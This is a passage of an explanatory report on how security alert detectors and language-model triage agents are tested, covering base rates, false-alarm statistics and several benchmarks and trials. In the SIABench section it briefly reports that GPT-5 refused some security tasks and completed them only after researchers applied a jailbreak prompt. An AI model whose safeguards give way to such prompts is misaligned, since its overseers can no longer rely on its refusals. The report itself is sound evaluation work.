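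### The same question for provenance detectors

Provenance-based detectors are more relevant to the problem of false alarms. They record cause and effect between events on a computer as a graph whose points are programs, files and network connections. For example, a graph might show that an email program saved a file, the file started a new program and that program contacted an unknown server. Most of the recent detectors use neural networks to learn what normal graphs look like, including all five that Xiao and colleagues tested.

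Developers of these detectors have reported near-perfect scores. Moon and colleagues examined one of them, ThreaTrace, which had a reported precision of 93.8%. It had raised 994 alarms on the CADETS recording, and only seven were on items that its own developers had labelled as part of the attack, a precision of 0.7%. The reported figure came from a generous count that credited the detector with every attack item within two steps of an alarm in the graph, so one alarm could earn credit for many items. An alarm close to an attack may well help an analyst, but by the same published counts, 843 of the 994 alarms were not within two steps of any attack item.

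Moon and colleagues also read the source code of nine systems and found that four had used the test labels to choose a model version or a threshold. They retrained two of these detectors and chose the final version without using the test labels. This roughly halved the scores on both recordings, although the ranking of the two detectors stayed the same.

Good test scores can also be partly due to luck. *PIDSMaker* (2026) notes that a neural detector's performance can vary a lot between training runs that differ only in their random starting point, yet most studies report a single run.

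Guerra and colleagues compared learned detectors with a simple one that lists every program name and location seen during training and flags any program not on the list. They used four recordings from a DARPA exercise and set all thresholds without the test data. For each recording, the table gives the best result from any of four learned detectors.

| Recording | Best area under the ROC curve, learned | Best F1, learned | F1 of the simple list |
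|---|---|---|---|
| Cadets | 84% | 0.7% | 2.1% |
| FiveDirections | 94% | 0.0% | 0.6% |
| Trace | 99.7% | 0.8% | 10.7% |
| Theia | 99.4% | 25.1% | 27.3% |

The areas under the curve look excellent, but at the thresholds a team would have used, the detectors found almost none of the attack on three of the four recordings. The simple list always had a higher F1 score, but it is not a real defence because it cannot flag an attacker who uses programs already on the machine.

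Theia was the exception. Its records are far more detailed, with names and commands filled in for 87% of the relevant fields, against 24% in Cadets. On Theia, the largest model, which Guerra and colleagues built themselves, clearly beat the other learned detectors. Lowering its threshold raised its F1 score to 62%, with about 3 false positives per 10,000 harmless programs. Guerra and colleagues chose this threshold by trying several on the test data, so the score shows what the model could do rather than what a team would have got in practice. The model's advantage on Theia fits the theory that a better model helps only when the data contain information it can use.

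Results on real attacks were mixed. One attack that Xiao and colleagues studied had infected more than 2,000 cloud servers to mine cryptocurrency. NodLink, the most successful of the five detectors, flagged 86% of the malicious programs on one server, but also about 39,800 harmless ones. The attack stood out partly because its commands were in an unusual encoding.

Orthrus, a conservative detector, flagged an average of 9 malicious and 9 harmless items on the same server over ten runs. That is about 50% precision, and one correct alarm might be enough to lead an analyst to the intruder. But in another count from the same study, all six alarms Orthrus raised about this attack were false.

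Larger models have therefore narrowed the gap, mostly on tasks other than detecting attacks and on data with enough detail. None of these re-tests shows a learned detector reliably catching real attacks at a false-alarm rate near 1 in 100,000.

### How many harmless cases a test needs

A test can also be too small to give a reliable false-alarm rate. If a detector sees 50 harmless events and raises no false alarms, its measured rate is zero, but its true rate could be several percent.

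If the true false-alarm rate is r, the chance of no false alarms among n independent harmless events is (1 − r)^n, which is close to e^(−rn) when r is small. Testers usually rule out any rate that would produce no false alarms less than 5% of the time. The chance falls to 5% when rn is about 3, so after a test with no false alarms, the true rate could still be as high as about 3/n. Statisticians call this the rule of three.

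| Harmless events with no false alarm | Highest plausible false-alarm rate | False alarms a day this would allow on Axelsson's network |
|---|---|---|
| 50 | 6% | 6,000 |
| 1,000 | 0.3% | 300 |
| 30,000 | 1 in 10,000 | 10 |
| 300,000 | 1 in 100,000 | 1 |

To have a good chance of passing the largest of these tests, a detector needs a false-alarm rate much lower than the one it has to prove. With a true rate of exactly 1 in 100,000, it would raise about three false alarms in 300,000 events, and would pass, by raising none, only 5% of the time. With a true rate of 1 in a million, it would pass about three times out of four.

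Axelsson's hypothetical office would produce 300,000 events in three days. Collecting 300,000 alerts, to test software that sorts them, takes longer. NCSA's analysts received about 13,800 alerts a day, so they would need about three weeks, and an organisation with 100 alerts a day would need eight years. Somebody also has to confirm that the cases were harmless, and events from one machine on one afternoon are too alike to count as independent.

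The same arithmetic affects how developers set thresholds. Developers of provenance detectors commonly run the model on a period of harmless activity and set the threshold at the highest score. Moon and colleagues point out that, if the activity stays the same, a new harmless item has a 1 in N + 1 chance of exceeding the highest of N earlier scores. The amount of data therefore determines the false-alarm rate, whatever the quality of the model. For a rate of 1 in 100,000, a developer needs about 100,000 harmless items. When Moon and colleagues reduced this data for one detector, the typical number of false positives rose from 2 to 464 with the same model and test.

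### What a convincing test would contain

A good test would use harmless activity from the kind of network where the detector will run, in its natural order, with training data from before the test period. Testers can measure the false-alarm rate on a long stretch of this activity and the detection rate on separate attacks, since waiting for an attack to occur naturally could take years. They can then use Bayes' theorem to calculate precision for a given network's base rate. They should publish that base rate and say whether they count alarms from attempted attacks and benign triggers as real.

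The test should also set the number of alarms in advance, as Ho and colleagues did at Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory, and report how many of those alarms are real and how many attacks they reveal. Moon and colleagues ask researchers to declare this number before the test, and used 10, 100 and 1,000 items in their own study. On the CADETS recording, about 7 of Orthrus's 100 highest-scoring items were real, averaged over 40 training runs. A team would have had to check the top 1,228 items on average to find at least one sign of every attack.

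Even these figures overstate a detector's performance, because they are calculated by ranking all the alerts after the test has ended. A real queue fills up during the day. In one replay with a limit of ten alerts, earlier alerts had already used up the limit when the two about the attack arrived, so the system discarded both.

If software dismisses alerts, testers must also look for attacks among the dismissed ones. They can give a random sample of these alerts to analysts who don't know how the software classified them. By the rule of three, if the analysts check 300 dismissed alerts and find no attack, up to 1% of dismissed alerts could still be real attacks. At NCSA's volume that would be more than 100 a day, far more than is plausible. An audit of this size would reveal a system that is badly wrong, but probably not one that misses an intruder once a year.

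Planted attacks fill some of that gap. A team of testers attacks the network without telling the analysts and records how many of the attacks lead to an investigation. If a detector catches all 30 planted attacks, its true miss rate is probably below 10%. But testers can plant only the attacks they think of, and a staged attack can easily be too obvious, as the Mirai recording shows. Audits can turn up attacks that no tester thought of, so using both methods is more convincing than using either alone.

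MITRE's ATT&CK Evaluations are the best-known public tests of commercial products. MITRE's staff imitate the methods of known criminal or state-backed groups and record which steps of the attack each product detects. For years these tests measured only detection, so a product that flagged everything would have done very well. In the 2024 round, MITRE mixed harmless actions with the attack steps for the first time and recorded which products flagged the harmless actions.

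This was an improvement, since it exposes products that get high detection rates by flagging ordinary administrative work. But a staged exercise can include only dozens, or perhaps hundreds, of harmless actions. A product that passes 50 of them without a false alarm could still flag 6% of similar actions. To show a rate of 1 in 100,000, MITRE would need about 300,000 harmless actions. Vendors also know that a test is under way and can adjust their products for it, which they cannot do on an ordinary customer's network.

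## How well do language-model agents sort alerts?

A conventional detector judges an event from the data it receives, but a language-model agent can search the organisation's logs for more. Several teams have tested agents on alerts, with mixed results, and nearly all the tests contain a far higher proportion of attacks than a real alert queue does.

### How an agent investigates an alert

An agent is a language model running in a loop. A program gives the model the text of the alert and a list of tools, such as a SIEM search. The model writes a request for a tool, the program runs it and returns the result, and the model writes either another request or a verdict. Researchers call this loop ReAct, from "reason" and "act".

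Banstola, Al Faisal and Ou (2026), in *Experiences of Using Agentic AI to Fill Tooling Gaps*, describe an agent they built for a university SOC after working there as entry-level analysts. They ran an open-weight model on the SOC's own machines so that no data left the network. One real alert from November 2025 reported that a university address had contacted an outside server, and that the traffic matched a rule for a backdoor called SteamCleanup. The agent took six steps:

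1. It searched the SIEM for traffic between the two addresses and found repeated connections.
2. It looked up the server on VirusTotal, a service that collects verdicts from many security scanners. Of 95 scanners, 17 flagged the server's domain name and none flagged its numerical address.
3. It searched a second set of logs for the internal address behind the public one in the alert.
4. It looked up which computer had been using that internal address at the time.
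5. It found the computer's owner in the university's directory.
6. It wrote a report concluding that the computer was probably compromised, and recommended isolating it and blocking the server.

Only the first two steps help decide whether the alert is real. The other lookups identify the computer and its owner, which an analyst needs in order to act. Doing these lookups by hand takes time, and the researchers spent 36% less time in total on eight tickets with the agent than without it.

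The six steps would not reveal an innocent explanation, such as a lecturer studying the malware. *Automated Alert Classification and Triage (AACT)* (2025), which describes an earlier triage system, notes that analysts at managed providers often lack such knowledge about each customer. An agent lacks it too unless somebody has recorded it where the agent can search.

### Five strategies on the same 1,247 alerts

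*From Investigation Failures to Reliable SOC Agents* (Tsegai, Kantchelian and colleagues, October 2026) presents ALERT-BENCH, the most detailed public test of such agents. The test replayed four days of logs from a staged attack on a company-like network through a SIEM, which raised alerts as it would on a live network. For each alert, an agent could search the surrounding logs and then had to escalate or dismiss it. Of the 1,247 alerts in the sample, 225 came from the attack and 1,022 were harmless.

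Tsegai and colleagues compared five common ways of organising an agent's work. All five used GPT-4.1, a model from April 2025 that is well behind the strongest current ones. The last row of the table shows AIDA, their own design. Some of the counts are calculated from the published scores.

| Strategy | How it works | Attack alerts missed | Harmless alerts escalated |
|---|---|---|---|
| Direct-Prompt | Up to 3 searches, then a verdict | 91 (40%) | 1 |
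| ReAct | Up to 5 searches, each chosen after seeing the last result | 116 (52%) | 15 |
| Self-Consistency | Three ReAct investigations and a majority vote | 122 (54%) | 3 |
| Self-Refine | Investigates, then criticises and revises its own verdict | 115 (51%) | 65 |
| Chain-of-Verification | Investigates, then writes and answers checking questions | 158 (70%) | 69 |
| AIDA | Separate agents investigate, challenge and judge | 7 (3%) | 12 |

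Each of the five common strategies missed at least 40.4% of the attack alerts. The simplest did best, and the one that used the most computation did worst.

Of the 602 missed attacks across all five strategies, 211 came from investigations in which no search returned a record. ReAct dismissed 98.6% of attack alerts when none of its searches returned a record, compared with 30.3% when at least one did. Direct-Prompt dismissed 80% of attack alerts after finding nothing, and the other four strategies each dismissed at least 88%.

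An empty search was almost no evidence of whether an alert was real, but the agents treated it as strong evidence that the alert was harmless. They found no records and dismissed the alert in about 18% of investigations into harmless alerts and 19% of investigations into attacks, so this outcome had a likelihood ratio of about 1.

This mistake would be hard to notice in practice. Even in ALERT-BENCH, where 18% of alerts were attacks, 937 of the 1,148 dismissals after empty searches were correct. In a queue where 1 alert in 10,000 is real, practically all such dismissals would be correct, and a team checking a sample would probably conclude that the agent was working well.

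Having the model check its own work made its verdicts less accurate. Self-Refine changed 95 verdicts, correcting 16 and turning 79 correct ones wrong. Chain-of-Verification corrected 25 and turned 132 wrong. In most of Self-Refine's changes, the model had found no new records and only reinterpreted the ones it already had.

Most of the missed attacks were recognisable. Of the 225 attacks, 199 were caught by at least one of the five strategies, but no single strategy caught more than 134. Four of the five strategies also found fewer records, on average, before dismissing an alert than before escalating one, although nobody is likely to look at a dismissed alert again.

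### A design that searches harder before dismissing

Tsegai and colleagues designed AIDA to fix these faults. It divides the work among four parts:

- The Strategist chooses what to search for and then commits to a verdict, citing the records that support it.
- The Executor, an ordinary program with no language model, runs the searches. It records "found nothing" separately from "the search failed".
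- The Adversary looks for errors and gaps in the verdict. It can see the records but not the Strategist's reasoning, so it is less likely to repeat the same mistake.
- The Judge reads both sides and either decides or asks for another round of searches. To dismiss an alert, the Judge needs evidence of an innocent explanation or a reasonably complete search.

For example, one harmless alert involved a user who had logged in to the mail server seven times in three minutes from a single internal address. The Strategist labeled this an automated attack with 95% confidence. The Adversary's counterargument was that there had been no failed logins and nothing from outside the network, and that a mail program reconnecting would look the same. The Judge dismissed the alert.

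AIDA missed 3.1% of the attack alerts and sent 18.4% of all alerts to analysts. Of the alerts it dismissed, 99.3% were harmless. It took 12.7 seconds per alert on average. It cost about 11 cents per alert, compared with under 2 cents for Direct-Prompt.

The Judge overruled the Strategist 31 times, each time correctly stopping the escalation of a harmless alert. This cut false escalations from 43 to 12 but did not recover any missed attacks, so the drop in misses must have come from the Strategist. The Strategist's instructions state that an empty search does not make an alert harmless and that, for a scan, the alert text may be the only evidence.

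In a smaller test on 300 alerts, the Strategist working alone scored almost as well as the full design and used less than a fifth of the computation. The difference in scores was not statistically significant. A team might get most of the benefit just by rewriting its agent's instructions.

The researchers had adjusted AIDA's instructions using 170 other alerts from the same recording, so the instructions may suit that recording especially well. However, AIDA also did well on a second recording with different kinds of attack, where it caught 19 of 20 attack alerts and escalated 2 of 317 harmless ones. For the attack alert it missed, the Strategist agent searched for a web path that appeared only once in the logs and found only the original alert, and the other agents accepted that result.

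AIDA's results depended heavily on the underlying model, and larger models did not always do better. Qwen3.5 9B, a small open-weight model, matched GPT-4.1 on the 300 alerts with an F1 score of 95%. GPT-OSS 120B, which is more than ten times as large, scored 72%, and Llama 3.1 8B scored 10%.

### The same results at a real base rate

AIDA escalated 218 attack alerts and 12 of the 1,022 harmless ones, so about 95% of its escalations were real. Its false-alarm rate was 1.2%, and its likelihood ratio was about 83. At NCSA, about 1 alert in 10,000 came from a successful attack. The table is based on the assumption that AIDA would have the same detection and false-alarm rates there.

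| | ALERT-BENCH | 10,000 alerts at NCSA's base rate |
|---|---|---|
| Attack alerts | 225 | 1 |
| Harmless alerts | 1,022 | 9,999 |
| Attack alerts escalated | 218 | 0.97 |
| Harmless alerts escalated | 12 | 117 |
| Precision | 95% | 0.8% |

Precision falls from 95% to under 1% even though the agent performs just as well. The second recording gives a slightly better result, with a false-alarm rate of 0.6% and a precision of about 1.5%, but that false-alarm rate is based on only two false escalations.

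An agent like this could still be very useful. An analyst would have 118 alerts to check instead of 10,000. Only about 1 in 120 would be real, but that is far above the 1 in 5,000 at which a $10 check breaks even if a missed break-in costs $50,000.

F1 scores are a poor guide to which design is best when attacks are rare. Direct-Prompt had a lower F1 score than AIDA, 74% against 96%, because it missed many attacks. But it made only one false escalation, which gives it a likelihood ratio of about 600 and a precision of nearly 6% at NCSA's base rate. One error is too few to measure the false-escalation rate well, and the true rate could plausibly be five times as high.

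Under the same costs, AIDA is still the better choice at this base rate. Over 10,000 alerts, it would cost about $2,000 more than Direct-Prompt in computation and false escalations, but it would be 37 percentage points more likely to catch the one real attack, an improvement worth almost $19,000. Its advantage would disappear if real attacks were rarer than about 1 alert in 90,000, which is close to their rate at the managed security provider.

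### Most of the "attacks" were scans

All of this assumes that AIDA would detect a break-in as reliably as it detected the attack alerts in ALERT-BENCH, which were nearly all scans. Of the 225 attack alerts, 126 came from a program guessing folder names on a web server, 94 from a search for weak points in WordPress (a program for building websites), and 3 from a scan for other services. Only 2 came from an intruder trying to gain administrator rights on a machine.

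AIDA caught 217 of the 220 web scans, none of the 3 service scans and 1 of the 2 attempts to gain administrator rights. Catching one of two is consistent with a true detection rate anywhere from about 1% to 99% for intruders already on a machine. Three of its seven misses were log lines identical to harmless ones except for the time and a process number, so no model could have distinguished them using the line alone.

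A real queue would also contain many scans, but analysts would count them as attack attempts. At least 27% of the alerts at NCSA were attempts, nearly all of them scans. If AIDA escalated these as reliably as it did the web scans, it would send analysts about 2,750 of every 10,000 alerts, only one of them from a successful attack. NCSA already blocks most of these scanners automatically. A team without automatic blocking would have to tell the agent to ignore failed scans, and ALERT-BENCH did not test whether an agent can reliably tell those from successful attacks.

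The test was also easier than it looks. All 220 web-scan alerts came from two of the SIEM's rules, which fire when a web server answers requests with an error, and neither produced any of the harmless alerts in the sample. A filter that escalated everything from those two rules and dismissed the rest would have caught 220 of the 225 attack alerts with no false escalations, beating AIDA on both measures without running any searches. The filter would fail elsewhere, since a broken link on a website also causes errors, and nobody could have written it without seeing the labels. But an agent could still score high on this test without investigating anything.

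Most of the harmless alerts were also simple, including 433 ordinary logins to a mail server, 273 notices about encrypted connections and 25 reports that an antivirus program had updated itself. Few of them would have been as hard to dismiss as the alerts about hired testers and misleading website names at NCSA. An agent's false-alarm rate on a real queue could therefore be well above 1.2%.

### Other tests of agents

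An earlier test, SIABench, gave much better results for newer models. Jajodia, Sultana and colleagues (2026), in *Before You Hand Over the Wheel*, gave agents an alert and a recording of about 10,000 packets of network traffic, and asked whether the alert was real. The agents could run analysis programs on the recording. In a first set of 100 alerts, half of them real, GPT-5 got 98 right. In a second set of 35, it got 34 right. The table combines the two sets.

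| Model | Real alerts recognised (of 55) | Harmless alerts called real (of 80) | Precision if 1 alert in 10,000 is real |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 52 | 0 | 0.25% or more |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 54 | 7 | 0.1% |
| DeepSeek-Reasoner | 51 | 12 | 0.06% |
| GPT-4o-mini | 47 | 34 | 0.02% |

GPT-5 raised no false alarms on the 80 harmless alerts, but that sample is far too small to show that it would work on a real queue. By the rule of three, its true false-alarm rate could be nearly 4%, so the last column gives only a lower limit. Its precision could be anywhere from 0.25% to almost 100%.

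The agents in SIABench also had less to find than those in ALERT-BENCH, because Jajodia and colleagues had already selected the recording that went with each alert. GPT-5 at first refused some of the security tasks as breaches of its usage policy, and completed them only after the researchers used a jailbreak prompt.

SIABench also had a harder part, with 25 staged incidents and 229 questions about what the attacker had done. Claude Sonnet 4.5 correctly answered an average of 82% of the questions per incident, but got every question right in only 8 of the 25 incidents. It correctly answered all of the questions about reconnaissance, which includes scanning, but only 71% of those about how the attacker first got in. This fits the results on ALERT-BENCH, where nearly everything AIDA caught was a scan.

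Models have improved quickly on this part of the test. GPT-4o averaged 58%, Claude 3.5 Sonnet 71% and Claude Sonnet 4.5 82%. Stronger models have come out since, so agents can probably do better now.

Some agents avoid mistakes by not giving a definite verdict. Eilertsen, Mavroeidis and Grov (2026), in *Towards Agentic Investigation of Security Alerts*, gave four models a summary of the network logs and an alert that read only "Suspicious behaviour". None of them ever recognised the attack. The researchers then ran the same models in a fixed workflow, in which one call to the model chose from a list of searches, another summarised the results and a third gave a verdict of malicious, benign or uncertain. Each model ran the workflow 100 times on half an hour of logs from an attack and 100 times on half an hour of logs from ordinary activity.

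| Model | Attack runs called malicious | Harmless runs called benign | Harmless runs called uncertain |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5-mini | 100% | 0% | 100% |
| Qwen3 30B | 95% | 85% | 14% |
| Claude 3 Haiku | 94% | 89% | 10% |
| Gemma 3 27B | 81% | 52% | 48% |

GPT-5-mini caught the attack every time but never cleared the harmless activity. If a person has to check every uncertain case, GPT-5-mini sends them every alert, so its likelihood ratio is 1 and it saves no work. Claude 3 Haiku sends them all of the attack runs and 11% of the harmless ones, a ratio of about 9. That would raise the odds that an alert it sends on is real, but in a queue where 1 in 10,000 alerts is real, fewer than 1 in 1,000 of those it sends on would be.

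Eilertsen and colleagues argue that an uncertain verdict is better than a wrong one, which is true of any single alert. The 100 runs all used the same half-hour of harmless logs, so they measure how consistent each model was rather than how it would handle 100 different alerts. The attack was also blatant, with 286 failed logins to one account.

Help Net Security's *What researchers learned about building an LLM security workflow* concludes that the structure around a model matters far more than the model itself. But added structure can also make results worse. On ALERT-BENCH, the checking stage in Chain-of-Verification raised the number of missed attacks from 104 to 158. The workflow that helped in the Norwegian study made the model look at more evidence, while the checking stages mostly made it reconsider evidence it already had.

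A team that can't read all its alerts needs to know which to read first, and language models seem to be worse at rating how serious alerts are than at telling real ones from false ones. In *Possibilities and limitations of using large language models (LLMs) for alert classification*, Rieger, Shah and colleagues (2026) gave 178 hand-labelled alerts to eight general-purpose models. Several models recognised most of the real alerts, but their precision was consistently low when they had to rate alerts as low, medium, high or critical. Some caught most of the serious alerts only by rating many minor ones as serious too.

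A linear support vector machine, a simple method from the 1990s that draws a straight dividing line through the data, had the best F1 score at telling real alerts from false ones. The comparison slightly favours this older method because it learned from labelled alerts like those in the test. But a SOC that has recorded its past decisions has such labels, and the method costs almost nothing to run.

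*CORTEX* (Wei, Tay and colleagues, 2025) also uses several agents, and it is closer to real conditions because its alerts came from companies' SOCs. The researchers collected several thousand investigations, each with the analyst's steps and final decision. One agent chooses which kinds of check an alert needs, specialised agents carry them out, and another combines the findings. The system escalates the alert if any check finds a reason to.

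CORTEX reached an F1 score of 78% on alerts that needed action, against 66% for a single agent with the same tools, but it took two and a half minutes per alert instead of 45 seconds. Its published false-positive rate was 14.2%, against 24.9% for the single agent, but it is unclear what this rate measures. Wei and colleagues calculate it on "non-actionable predictions that disagree with ground truth", which would usually mean the share of dismissed alerts that should have been escalated. In that case, CORTEX was wrong about one dismissal in seven. If the rate has its standard meaning instead, CORTEX would escalate about 1,400 of every 10,000 harmless alerts. Either error rate would be too high for CORTEX to run without an analyst checking its work.

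### What companies have measured on their own alerts

Companies' own figures come from real alerts, but neither Elastic's nor Microsoft's is a false-alarm rate that can go directly into Bayes' theorem. Elastic's 92% is the share of verdicts that its security staff thought were right, and Microsoft's 99% is the share of automatic shutdowns that were justified.

The most detailed of these figures come from CrowdStrike, whose software watches for attacks on individual computers. In February 2025 it launched a triage product trained on what it called "millions of real-world triage decisions". In *Cybersecurity Detection Classification with Reasoning-enabled Language Models*, Khanna, Nandan and colleagues (2026) then trained a 30-billion-parameter open model to reason about each alert before labelling it malicious or benign. They used Windows alerts that CrowdStrike's analysts had already labelled.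 They trained the model on eight weeks of alerts, adjusted it on the next two weeks, and tested it on the 42,686 alerts from the week after that.

CrowdStrike's *Teaching AI to Reason Through Detection Triage* reports that the company's trained model was right about 82.6% of the test alerts, while leading general-purpose models, some many times larger, were right about 55% to 71%. Their scores are far below GPT-5's 98% on SIABench, which suggests that real alerts are much harder than those in public tests.

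The system's confidence matters more here than its accuracy, because the software should close an alert only when it is nearly certain. Reasoning before giving a label made confidence harder to judge. Once the model's reasoning concluded that an alert was malicious, the model was almost certain to write "malicious", whether or not the reasoning was right. Khanna and colleagues therefore trained a second model to read the reasoning and estimate the chance that the verdict was correct.

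CrowdStrike's analysts said they would let software close alerts if 98% of the closed ones were benign. The researchers set the system's threshold for closing alerts to meet that target on the two earlier weeks of data. At that setting, the system could close 64.8% of the benign alerts, compared with 21.8% for a model that gave a label without reasoning. But in the test week, only 90.8% of the alerts it closed were benign, so 92 of every 1,000 were malicious instead of the 20 the analysts had agreed to.

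The paper points out this drop, but CrowdStrike's article reports the 64.8% at 98% precision on the test data and calls the closing safe. This is another example of drift, and it happened quickly, since the threshold was only a week or two out of date.

The number of attacks this would miss depends on what share of that week's alerts were malicious. If half were, the system would have closed about 7% of the malicious alerts, or roughly 1,400. If 30% were, it would have closed about 15% of them.

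The results are also hard to apply to other queues because precision depends on the share of alerts that are malicious. The system has a setting for pushing urgent alerts to the front, at which 99% of the alerts it calls malicious should be malicious. At that setting, it found 53% of the malicious alerts. If half of CrowdStrike's alerts were malicious, 99% precision would require a likelihood ratio of only 99, which would give 1% precision in a queue where 1 alert in 10,000 is malicious. If a tenth were malicious, the ratio would be about 900 and the precision in that queue about 8%.

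The 98% standard for closing alerts makes sense only where malicious alerts are common. They are so rare at NCSA that a program could easily meet the standard by closing every alert without reading it.

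## What happens when analysts work with an AI's verdicts?

In most organisations that use AI to sort alerts, a person still reads at least some of its verdicts before acting. People may catch the AI's mistakes or copy them, so their combined accuracy can differ a lot from that of either alone. The best evidence on this comes from *Randomized Controlled Trials for Phishing Triage Agent* (Bono, 2025), which tested a Microsoft product with professional analysts. Bono works at Microsoft, but the paper gives enough detail for readers to check its conclusions.

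### Microsoft's trial

Employees of large companies report hundreds or thousands of suspicious emails to their SOC every week, and most are harmless. Microsoft sells an agent that judges these reports. For the trial, Bono drew 93 emails at random from those Microsoft employees had reported, and experts judged 11 of them (12%) malicious.

The trial had 167 security analysts from outside Microsoft. Each judged a queue of 25 emails as malicious or not, using screenshots, the text of the email and its attachments. The pay depended on speed and accuracy, and a malicious email counted four times as much as a harmless one. Bono assigned the analysts at random to three groups:

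- The control group (52 people) saw the emails in random order and heard nothing about AI.
- The "Aware" group (56) saw the emails that the agent called malicious first, along with each verdict and a short explanation. Bono told them that 80% of the agent's "malicious" verdicts and 95% of its "not malicious" verdicts were correct.
- The "Blind" group (59) saw the emails in the same order as the Aware group, but did not know that an agent had sorted them.

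The agent had judged all 93 emails correctly, but only 11 of them were malicious, too few to show that it never misses one. On larger samples, Microsoft measured its precision and detection rate at about 80%. Bono therefore planted two false verdicts in each queue: one of the five malicious emails was labeled "not malicious", and one of the 20 harmless emails was labeled "malicious".

The main result is the number of malicious emails that the Aware group found per minute, compared with the control group.

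| Agent's precision and detection rate | Malicious share of emails | Malicious emails found per minute, compared with control |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | 12% | 6.5 times as many |
| 80% | 12% | 5.0 times as many |
| 100% | 20% | 4.0 times as many |
| 80% | 20% | 3.1 times as many |

The paper's main figure, 6.5, assumes an agent that makes no mistakes. Given Microsoft's own measurements, a customer would probably get something closer to 5.0.

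These figures also assume that analysts never open an email the agent calls "not malicious", which is how the product works. In the trial, the analysts judged all 25 emails, and Bono then calculated what would have happened if they had read only the flagged ones. Around 80% of the gain came from this sorting, and the Blind group got that part of the gain without seeing any verdicts. An older kind of classifier that sorted emails equally well would presumably deliver most of the gain too, without written explanations.

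Bono also plots the gain against the share of emails that are malicious, and the gain rises steeply as that share falls. The curve is too optimistic because it holds the agent's precision fixed. In the test queues, the agent flagged 80% of malicious emails and 5% of harmless ones, a likelihood ratio of 16. At those rates, its precision is 80% when 20% of emails are malicious, but only 46% when 5% are.

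### Analysts who saw a wrong verdict

The planted mistakes show how much the agent's verdicts swayed people. The table gives the share of emails that each group judged correctly.

| Type of email | Agent's verdict | Control group | Aware group |
|---|---|---|---|
| Malicious | Malicious (right) | 82% | 88% |
| Harmless | Not malicious (right) | 65% | 86% |
| Harmless | Malicious (wrong) | 52% | 46% |
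| Malicious | Not malicious (wrong) | 83% | 54% |

The last row matters most. Analysts who saw the agent's verdicts missed 46% of the malicious emails it had wrongly cleared, while the control group missed 17%. This gap is very unlikely to be due to chance.

Researchers call this automation bias, which the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) describes as relying too much on automated outputs and discounting information that contradicts them. *Trusting the Tool* (2026) distinguishes errors of commission, in which people follow bad advice, from errors of omission, in which they overlook a problem that the software did not flag. Studies of aviation found both long before language models existed.

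In Microsoft's trial, only omissions clearly increased. The Aware group wrongly accepted 54% of the false "malicious" verdicts, but the control group, which had no advice, also judged 48% of those emails malicious, and the difference was not statistically significant. The Aware group also spent longer on malicious emails, about 2.8 minutes each against 1.9. (The paper labels these times as seconds, but they fit its totals only as minutes.) Bono concludes that analysts did not simply approve the agent's "malicious" verdicts. That seems fair, though they were much less sceptical of its verdicts that an email was not malicious.

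On a typical queue, agreeing with the agent's "not malicious" verdicts spared the Aware group about four false alarms but led it to miss about 0.3 more attacks. That is a good trade if a miss does less than about 14 times as much harm as a false alarm. In Bono's scoring, a miss was only four times as bad, so the analysts did well to defer. With the ratio of 500 that Ulvila and Gaffney used for network intrusions, deferring would have done far more harm than good.

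### Should the agent close emails that nobody reads?

Bono argues that the agent should be allowed to clear emails without human review. Reading the cleared emails takes most of an analyst's time, and a human check adds little protection because analysts tend to agree with the agent about them. The detection rate with the imperfect agent was also not significantly lower than the control group's.

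That last point is weaker than it sounds because the trial was too small to settle it. Bono tested whether detection stayed within 3 percentage points of the manual rate. After an adjustment for analysts' experience, detection was 4 points lower, but the published statistics imply a margin of error of roughly 12 points either way. A true loss of 15 points would fit the data about as well as a gain of 7.

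We can also use the published shares to calculate what happens to 100 malicious emails under three arrangements if the agent detects 80 of them.

| Arrangement | Caught | Missed | Minutes per 25 emails |
|---|---|---|---|
| Analysts work alone | 79 | 21 | 57 |
| Agent closes what it clears, analysts read the rest | 70 | 30 | about 13 |
| Analysts see the agent's verdicts and read everything | 81 | 19 | 51 |

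In the middle row, the agent closes 20 malicious emails that nobody sees, and analysts wrongly dismiss about 10 of the 80 it flags. Even perfect analysts could catch no more than 80. In the bottom row, analysts are biased but still catch 11 of the 20 emails the agent got wrong, so their check has some value.

But in the test queues, an analyst would spend about 70 minutes reading cleared emails for each additional malicious one caught, and in a live queue with 12% malicious emails, about two hours. At $1 a minute for an analyst's time, as in the earlier example of a $10 check, reading everything in the live queue pays for itself when a missed phishing email costs more than about $120 on average. Some organisations would put the cost far above that, because one stolen password can let an intruder in. A team that already can't get through its queue may still do better to close the cleared emails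 and spend the time elsewhere.

The planted misses may also make analysts look better than they are, because Bono made them by changing the verdict on emails that the agent had recognised as malicious. Emails that fool the agent are probably harder to recognise, and analysts might catch fewer of them.

Auditing a random sample of closed emails is a compromise that would not prevent most misses but would let the team estimate how many there are. If 12% of emails are malicious and the agent is 80% precise and detects 80% of attacks, about 1 in 37 closed emails is malicious, so a sample of 300 would contain about eight. Finding a malicious email also lets the team search other inboxes for copies.

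Judging by the trial, auditors who saw the agent's verdicts would find only about four of the eight, and the team would think the agent twice as good as it is. Auditors who didn't see them would find about seven, but they would also wrongly flag about 100 of the harmless emails, so an expert would have to review their findings. *Trusting the Tool* describes a related method that reduces over-reliance by having people commit to their own answer before they see the AI's.

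An audit this small is informative only because so many reported emails are malicious. A team would learn little from an audit of the same size on a queue like NCSA's.

### Trials without planted mistakes

Another randomised study had more favourable results. In Cloud Security Alliance's *Beyond the Hype* (2025), 148 security professionals each investigated two simulated alerts, either by hand or with an AI investigation product from Dropzone AI. The group with AI was 45% faster on an alert about unauthorised access to files in Amazon's cloud storage and 61% faster on one about a burst of failed logins to Microsoft accounts.

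The alliance says that this group was also 22% and 29% more accurate, but the published scores don't obviously support those figures. Virtualization Review's *Cloud Security Alliance AI Report Goes 'Beyond the Hype'* (2025) gives accuracy as 97% against 86% on the first alert and 85% against 81% on the second, which are relative gains of 13% and 5%. The alliance may have measured accuracy in more than one way.

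Dropzone AI has a stake in the result. The Cloud Security Alliance discloses that the company is a corporate member and supported the project, but says the company had no influence on the research. Dropzone now presents the study to customers as proof that its product works. Dropzone also reports that participants already rated AI 8.6 out of 10 before they started.

The study's design limits it more than its sponsorship does. Both alerts had already passed a first round of triage, so the study reveals little about how analysts sort a queue in which almost every alert is harmless. It also treats the two groups' similar confidence as a sign that people did not rely too heavily on the AI. But a study can't show whether people would follow the AI's wrong answers unless the AI gives some.

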